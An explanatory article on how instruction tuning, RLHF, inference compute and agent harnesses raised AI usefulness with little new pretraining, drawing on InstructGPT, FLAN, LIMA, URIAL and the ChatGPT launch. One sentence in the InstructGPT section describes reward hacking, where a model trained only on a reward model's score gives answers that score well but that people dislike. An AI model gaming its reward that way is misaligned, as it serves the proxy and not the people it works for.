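# Jumps in AI usefulness from post-training and elicitation without new pretraining compute

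## What can make a model more useful after pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the network learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly by making this stage bigger, but several of the sharpest improvements that users noticed involved little or no new pretraining. OpenAI tuned its model GPT-3 to follow instructions and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. It launched ChatGPT later that year on a base from the GPT-3.5 series, and in 2024 its o1 began a line of models that reason at length before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over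 100 experts, reported in February 2026 that gains came increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

### Pretraining and its smooth curve

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. The penalty is zero if that probability was one, and it grows as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty over the text is called the loss. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this step over billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model.

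Researchers measure the effort in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the training run takes. A rule of thumb comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A network with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to change the weights costs about twice that again, which makes 6N per token. For D tokens the pretraining compute C is therefore

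C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year.

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and plotted the loss against what they had spent. Where model size suited the budget and data were plentiful, the points followed a power law:

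L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly but dependably. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and one year's fivefold growth in compute lowers it by about 8%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Researchers were impressed that the trend showed no kink over eight orders of magnitude. *Scaling laws* like this are the main reason people expect AI to improve smoothly as its inputs grow.

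Scaling laws are also a weaker guarantee than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, writes the law with a floor of loss that no amount of compute removes, and treats it as a local empirical fit whose slope varies between experimental regimes. A low loss means only that the network is good at predicting how documents continue, which is a different skill from doing what somebody asks.

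When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 may produce more requests instead of an explanation. In the example in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, its continuation begins "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and adds similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction of text, since a line like that could well come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model predicts a pattern as if the request were on some random webpage. InstructGPT answered the same request, writing that people had gone to the moon and taken pictures, which they "sent back to the earth" for everyone to see.

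A larger base model would not necessarily have closed this gap. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al.), starts from the observation that making a model larger does not inherently make it better at following a user's intent.

### The weights, the answer and the harness

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it changes the model's weights further. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests with good answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining and only the text is different, so an answer becomes the most likely text to follow a request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the stages that follow. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they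 will prefer, and the language model then trains towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a model's work by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks instead of a model of human preferences. The model being trained attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Developers of reasoning models such as o1 rely heavily on this kind of reinforcement learning to train long chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

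Those steps use computation. By the rule above, a network with N parameters spends about 2N operations on each token it writes, so a chain of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times the computation of a 100-token reply. This is called inference compute, and a developer can increase it without changing the weights, by letting the model write more or by drawing several answers and choosing among them. The effect can be abrupt. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where performance rose sharply once researchers prompted models to work step by step, rather than improving gradually with model size. Reasoning models combine new weights with much longer answers, so working out how much of their advantage comes from each requires care.

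The harness is the software around the model. It matters most for agents, systems in which a model works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 configurations of model and harness, lists what this software settles: how tools appear to the model, what stays in its context, how errors come back to it, and when the agent tries again or stops. Small omissions count. If a command hangs and the harness has no time limit, the model simply receives nothing. (Bengio and colleagues use the word "scaffolding" for the same software.)

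Changing the harness can greatly raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Longer thinking explains little of the difference, because the model still reached 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Harness changes don't always have such a large effect. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, replacing a minimal harness with the fuller SWE-agent added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 4.1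 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

Researchers call it *elicitation* when a prompt, a harness or light training gets a model to show an ability it already has. Until then, the ability is a latent capability, meaning the model has it but doesn't show it in ordinary use.

### Benchmark scores, reliability, users and revenue

People who say that a model became much more useful may mean any of four quantities. The easiest to measure is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that the model gets right. Another is reliability on ordinary requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference with a consistency score, which is calculated by running an agent several times on each task, taking its success rate p on that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never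 solves the rest gets 50% on the benchmark, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. The first agent's consistency score is 1 and the second's is 0. A user can learn which tasks to hand over only with the first agent.

That paper's twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to rewording and faults, the ability to tell when failure is likely, and the harm that failures cause. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. The sample covers two benchmarks, so the gap between them may differ on other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study in which reasoning models lost as much as 65% of their performance when researchers rephrased the questions.

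A model's number of users depends on much besides its ability. A company can put an unchanged model behind a free and pleasant web page and gain millions of users in weeks, and it can lose them to a rival with a similar model. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. This is good evidence that people find the systems worth using, but it gives little indication of which technical step attracted them.

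Revenue can diverge from all of these measures. Free users bring in no direct revenue, while one contract with a large firm may bring in a lot but add few users. A jump in sales may also result from a change in prices. Revenue can lag a jump in scores by years because adoption takes time. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration in clinics and physician training, whereas coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release.

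### Two readings of a sharp gain

When scores jump but pretraining compute barely changes, one interpretation is that capability can jump even when inputs grow smoothly. This is the discontinuity reading, where a discontinuity is a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) comes close to this position when it describes the scale of pretraining as "decoupled" from frontier capability. Its main example is GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 after what the paper describes as less pretraining. Bengio and colleagues make a similar but more cautious claim, writing that OpenAI "likely" used less compute for GPT-5.

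*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements made after pretraining and found that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If so little spending can improve a model this much, a chart of spending is a poor guide to future progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of smooth forecasts, also argues that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

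On the late-use reading, the same small amount of compute suggests instead that pretraining had already produced the ability and later work put it to use. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.

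In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert likens the base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the year with. He says the best teams gain more speed during the season, by improving aerodynamics and systems, than they do from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. Some of the 13-point gain may come from high-quality web text used at the end of pretraining, which Lambert counts among the later techniques. He also acknowledges the main counterargument, that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

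*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of raw base models with the best scores that developers reach after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. The best post-trained scores rise steadily with compute, while the raw scores are erratic, and a base model trained with more compute sometimes does worse. This fits the idea that pretraining sets a model's potential and post-training realises it. However, developers with large pretraining budgets may also do the most careful post-training, which would produce the same pattern.

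Part of the disagreement is over what "capability" means. It did jump if the word means what an ordinary user gets, but perhaps not if it means the best that anyone could get out of the weights. Other inputs may also have grown while pretraining stayed flat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats improvements after pretraining as one more multiplier, which raises the yearly growth in effective training compute from over 10 times to over 30. That keeps total growth smooth, but nearly all the improvements behind the estimate date from 2022 and 2023, which is a short period for establishing a trend.

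The factual part of the dispute is about the next gain. It would probably look sudden to users on either reading, so its suddenness would not show which reading is right. If the discontinuity reading is right, someone who tested the base model hard beforehand, with good prompts and hundreds of attempts per problem, would not have found the new ability. Nobody could predict the date or size of the gain from compute charts, and further gains could follow on the same base model with no particular limit.

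If post-training mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, some of those hundreds of attempts should already be correct. The same technique should also improve a base model more if that model had more pretraining. Finally, each round of tuning should leave fewer abilities to bring out in a given base model, so gains should shrink until there is a larger pretraining run.

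## What did instruction tuning do for GPT-3?

OpenAI first let customers try an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 in January 2021, and a year later it made InstructGPT the default model in its API. The underlying networks were the GPT-3 models OpenAI had already pretrained, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The effect of the tuning is unusually easy to isolate because Ouyang and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of the same networks in 2022 and published how much compute the tuning took.

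### Demonstrations, rankings and the reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and judge answers to prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers who typed them into a test page for earlier InstructGPT models. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves because users of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased theirs as instructions.

The contractors first wrote good answers, called demonstrations. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model's loss on unseen demonstrations started to rise after one pass through the data, but people preferred the answers it gave after more passes, so OpenAI ran 16.

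Next, the contractors ranked answers that the models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine answers in order, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI used the pairs to train the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and gave each answer y to a request x a single score, r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

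where y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that a contractor should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. In a test on people whose rankings had played no part in its training, the reward model predicted the preferred answer 70% of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

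In the final stage, the language model wrote its own answers to some 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to increase

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model assigns to y. In the last term, z is a passage of pretraining text.

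The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score, which only approximates the contractors' judgement. A language model trained only to maximise this score can end up giving answers that score well but that people dislike. The term with β therefore penalises the model for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 22,000 times likelier than it was at the start loses 0.2 points of reward. This is a small penalty, since an answer that scores 0.2 points higher than another has only about a 55% chance of being preferred. But the model did poorly with no penalty, and also with one a hundred times larger.

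The term with γ rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning on customers' requests was damaging skills that those requests rarely required.

### Preferences, losses and cost

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons. Some of this gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best text, including worked examples, to place before a request so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. Against GPT-3 with the winning text, InstructGPT's share fell to 71% (±4 points). This lowered the odds in InstructGPT's favour from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, which closed roughly half the gap on the logarithmic scale that the reward model uses. Fine-tuning on demonstrations did better than the prompt,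 and reinforcement learning did better than both.

The best-known result is that contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at following requests, but it still lagged in knowledge and skill. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short passage, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%.

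OpenAI checked two possible sources of bias against GPT-3 in the comparisons. The test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, and the judges included people who had supplied the training data. The results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The tuned models also made up information less often, a kind of error that doesn't depend on taste. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, they did so 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

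Some benchmark scores fell. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt. F1 measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. Higher is better for every score.

| Test | GPT-3 | Tuned without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
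| DROP, reading with simple reasoning (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text repaired much of the damage, except on DROP. But when the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT's DROP score rose from 15.2 to 33.3, close to the 35.3 that GPT-3 scored with worked examples. Most of the loss on DROP probably came from how the model answered by default rather than from reduced ability.

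Compute figures from Ouyang and colleagues support OpenAI's estimate that tuning took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% of pretraining), and the reinforcement learning run took 60 (1.6%). Together they come to about 1.8% of pretraining, or 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3.1 × 10²³. Even this overstates the compute used for the new kind of training, since continuing to train on pretraining text roughly doubled the length of a reinforcement learning run. However, the figures are for single runs and leave out earlier experiments, and they don't count the contractors' work, which was the new input.

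InstructGPT followed requests in French and answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 did. Its 13,000 training demonstrations probably did not teach it French or programming, since over 96% of the data was English. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 tended to continue with multiple-choice options, but it answered the question about half the time. This is consistent with tuning having made an existing ability dependable, although the researchers picked the example by hand and did not measure the effect across many questions.

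### FLAN and the size of the base model

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had already shown in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) that instruction tuning carries over to types of task outside the training set. They started from a base model with 137 billion parameters and rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings per dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task. To test translation, for example, they tuned the model only on other groups.

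The result, called FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. The tuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining text. Models tuned on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on new kinds of task, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. Tuning did little where an instruction was redundant. On seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, many of them already written as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

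The FLAN result most relevant to the dispute about latent capability is that the gains from tuning depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved substantially on unfamiliar kinds of task, while the three smaller ones got worse. This fits the view that tuning can only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but the experiment can't distinguish that view from the researchers' own suggestion that learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity and left none for new ones.

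By contrast, tuning clearly helped OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the tests were different. FLAN was scored on whether it answered correctly on types of task that were not in its training data, whereas OpenAI's contractors judged answers to the sort of request that its model had been trained on. The choice of training data also matters a great deal. When OpenAI tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets, contractors rated it about level with a well-prompted GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, which dominate academic datasets, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

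### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Tuning needs little computing, and it may also need very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning and RLHF, which they call "alignment", teach it which style and format to use with people. They named this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

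They tested it by tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Three quarters were well-regarded posts from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 answers in the even tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing dataset. They then asked crowd workers to compare answers from the tuned model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

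People tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which was tuned from the same LLaMA network on 52,000 examples. This comparison isolates the effect of tuning better than the one with DaVinci003, which had different pretraining from LIMA. In a further experiment, ChatGPT rated answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The ratings did not improve when the model was tuned on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind, but they did improve when the tuning data had more varied prompts or better answers.

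The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from a test of conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 cases. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse, so the base model must already have had most of the skill.

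In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model's token choices with those of its base model. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with instruction tuning and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests, always writing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose rank changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals and warnings. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer and grew more alike as it went on.

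If the difference is mostly one of manner, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote one with a general description of a good assistant and three model answers, 671 words in all, and called the method URIAL. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
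|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the larger base model, the URIAL prompt did slightly better than Meta's own tuning. Tuned models sometimes even failed to give facts that their base models could give. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base model Mistral-7b gave the new name under the URIAL prompt, but its tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

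The token counts make the change look smaller than it is. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, so it was always continuing a good answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, a shift at 8% of positions still means about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and one early departure can turn an answer into a list of further questions. URIAL also depended on tuned models indirectly, because its sample answers were written in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 after it was known what people liked about them, which nobody could have done in 2021.

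### Where style runs out

Both LIMA and URIAL did well on tests where people or models judged open-ended answers, and such judges reward good presentation. Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned models from several families on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on standard benchmarks for tasks of this sort. Performance improved as the number of examples grew, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found that ratings stayed flat. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a model a good style but too few to make it good at mathematics.

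*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly by isolating the superficial part of what tuned models had learned and adding only that part to the base models. It reports that this was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but that the fully tuned models kept a clear lead on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions. The hypothesis therefore explains only part of what tuning does. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reaches a similar view after reviewing earlier tests, and adds that the abilities of reasoning models may be less superficial than the work on chat models suggested.

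Much of this argument suffered from the vagueness of the word "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the word with a measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that the program can be drastically shorter if it has access to a pretrained model. A prompt, a set of training examples and a change to the weights all count as ways of writing such a program, so the earlier experiments can be compared by length. URIAL's prompt is about 4 kilobytes of text, and LIMA's training set is about 3 megabytes before compression.

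The researchers estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using three models. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt a pretrained model to perform strongly. The researchers also followed models through successive stages of training. After pretraining alone, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. The lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

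This supports the late-use reading for abilities that a short prompt can bring out, which probably include much of what InstructGPT's customers wanted. The support is weaker for abilities that take a gigabyte to bring out, because a gigabyte can hold a great deal of new teaching. A base model that needs that much help to perform well does not have the ability in any sense that would matter to a user.

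## Was the launch of ChatGPT a jump in ability or in use?

OpenAI had been offering instruction-tuned models to customers for almost two years when it opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. GPT-3 gained a million users within two years of its release, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022), whereas ChatGPT reached a million in five days and 100 million in two months. The models' ability may have jumped that week, or people may have discovered an ability that OpenAI was already selling. The dates when OpenAI changed the base model, the tuning, the price and the interface can help distinguish these explanations.

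### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, customers used OpenAI's models through its API, which takes in text, returns a continuation and charges by the token. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces how the models sold through the API were developed from one another. "GPT-3.5" refers to every model in the table from code-davinci-002 onwards.

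| Date | Model | Base model | Tuning | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion parameters | None | Paid API |
| From January 2021 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3, later text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations and the model's own top-rated answers | Paid API |
| March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | New, trained on text and code | None | API |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Same method as text-davinci-001 | Paid API |
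| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Same as text-davinci-002 | RLHF added | Paid API, price unchanged |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model | RLHF with added dialogues | Free chat page |
| By March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Undisclosed, possibly smaller | Optimised for chat | API at a tenth of the price |

The base model changed in March 2022, more than eight months before the public took notice. Customers had little reason to notice either, because text-davinci-002 looked like another version of GPT-3 and OpenAI had not yet used the name GPT-3.5 in public. When ChatGPT came out, the trade publication AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update.

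The first model in this API series trained with RLHF was text-davinci-003, released within days of ChatGPT. Earlier text-davinci models had been trained on written demonstrations and on their own answers that human raters scored 7 out of 7. Any difference users saw between ChatGPT and the API models of a month earlier would therefore have included the effects of both RLHF and the chat page. The effect of RLHF was probably noticeable, since Ouyang and colleagues had found that people preferred models trained with it to models tuned on demonstrations alone.

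OpenAI (2022) says in its launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The reward model therefore learned to score replies by how well they fitted the conversation so far.

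### Did pretraining barely change?

People often describe ChatGPT as a leap made with almost no new pretraining, which is true of the step from the GPT-3.5 base model to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT started from a model in a series that finished training in early 2022, so the later work was tuning and product design. The launch post doesn't give the amount of compute used for tuning, but for InstructGPT the same method used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

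The claim fails for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, although it is hard to say by how much. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, estimates that GPT-3.5 took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3. The table marks this estimate as "Speculative", a label that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses for figures that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. GPT-3.5 could therefore have taken anywhere from less than a third of GPT-3's compute to nearly four times the table's estimate for GPT-4. Neither extreme is likely, but the eightfold increase is only a rough central guess. The number of parameters is also unconfirmed. The table suggests 175 billion, but notes that Microsoft researchers who gave the same number reportedly retracted their paper because they didn't know it.

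If the central guess is right, GPT-3.5 was a fairly ordinary step in scale. At fivefold growth a year, scale would have increased about fifteenfold in the roughly 20 months between GPT-3's release and the end of GPT-3.5's training.

The training data also changed. AIwire reported that OpenAI describes GPT-3.5 as trained on a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The code amounted to billions of lines from public sources such as GitHub. Training on that much code may make a base model better at programming, apart from any effect of compute or tuning.

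Comparing two API models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, gives a rough idea of how much the new base mattered, because OpenAI tuned them by the same method on different bases. Ye and colleagues tested six models on 21 language-understanding datasets, and on most tasks only the untuned GPT-3 did worse than text-davinci-001. The newer base is a likely reason text-davinci-002 did better, though OpenAI may also have used better tuning data for it. The jump from GPT-3 to ChatGPT therefore includes a substantial pretraining step as well as instruction tuning and a chat page.

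### What OpenAI's staff expected

The people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a breakthrough. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, collected their accounts from *Forbes* and *MIT Technology Review*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by it". In the autumn of 2022 the company shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew wide attention to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT as "an early demo of what's possible" with many limitations.

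John Schulman, one of the researchers, recalled in *MIT Technology Review*'s March 2023 oral history that he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive for people and to gain a following, but not to reach "this level of mainstream popularity". Jan Leike said the team had been surprised and was trying to catch up.

These accounts are good evidence that ChatGPT was not much more capable than the models OpenAI's staff already used, since the staff would have been the first to notice, but weaker evidence about how large the change was for everyone else. Sandhini Agarwal, who also worked on ChatGPT, said that the staff worked with the models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes". An employee who had watched the models improve month by month saw a small step in November 2022. Most of the public had never used a language model of this kind, so they saw all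 the progress since GPT-3, and much of the progress before it, at once.

### Users multiplied while test scores stayed level

Ye and colleagues' results allow a comparison between the growth in users and the change in measured ability, but they tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI sold through the API a few months after ChatGPT's launch, rather than the launch version of ChatGPT. They found it comparable to text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech and identifying how things mentioned in a text are related. Adding RLHF had also made little difference on these tasks, as text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002.

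One task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative about a particular feature, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Laptops, no examples in prompt | Laptops, three examples | Restaurants, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92.9 | 97.0 | 94.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 91.4 |
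| text-davinci-003 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 89.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

The untuned base model did best. Its scores come from only 100 reviews per dataset, so the margin of error is about five points. Still, there is no evidence here that later tuning added ability. The tuned models differ by only a few points when the prompt contains no examples.

GPT-4 came from a new pretraining run, and its advantage is much easier to see. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* scores that model at 106 on an index combining many benchmarks, compared with 122 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. By the estimates in *Compute-intensive models*, GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5, though the estimate for GPT-4 is also speculative.

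The user numbers are also rough. Thompson, a commentator, gathered them from announcements and press reports. For GPT-3 he counts "subscribed" users, most of whom would have been customers of a developer service, so people who used an app built on GPT-3 may be missing. Even so, users rose at least a hundredfold, from a million in two years to 100 million in two months, while the scores hardly moved. Better performance on standard language tests therefore does not explain what drew people to ChatGPT in December 2022.

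### Why a free chat page could release demand at once

Price alone is a poor explanation, because the API was already cheap. OpenAI charged $0.02 for 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so an exchange of a few hundred words cost about a cent. Customers could also use the API without writing code, by typing a prompt into a web page called the playground. But a newcomer had to find a site meant for developers, accept metered charges and work out how to phrase a request before knowing whether the answers were any good.

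The effects of obstacles like these multiply. Suppose that one interested person in ten would put up with each of the three. If the obstacles are independent, only one in a thousand becomes a user. Removing one obstacle raises this to one in a hundred, and removing all three raises it to everyone interested, a thousandfold increase with the same model. The true multiplier would be smaller because the obstacles overlap: someone who is comfortable on a developer site is probably also willing to pay. Still, a few modest changes made on the same day can produce a jump in use that none of them would have produced alone.

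The chat window also did some work that API users had to do themselves. A language model does not remember earlier requests, so the software behind a chat page saves the conversation and sends all of it to the model with each new message. Customers could get the same effect in the playground by keeping the earlier exchange in the prompt, but few newcomers would have known to do this. The chat window made follow-up requests such as "make it shorter" easy, and users could fix a badly worded request in their next message instead of learning to write better prompts.

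Word of mouth could then spread faster than it had for the API. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT. A screenshot of a conversation shows what the tool does and how to use it, and anyone who saw one could try the same request for free within minutes.

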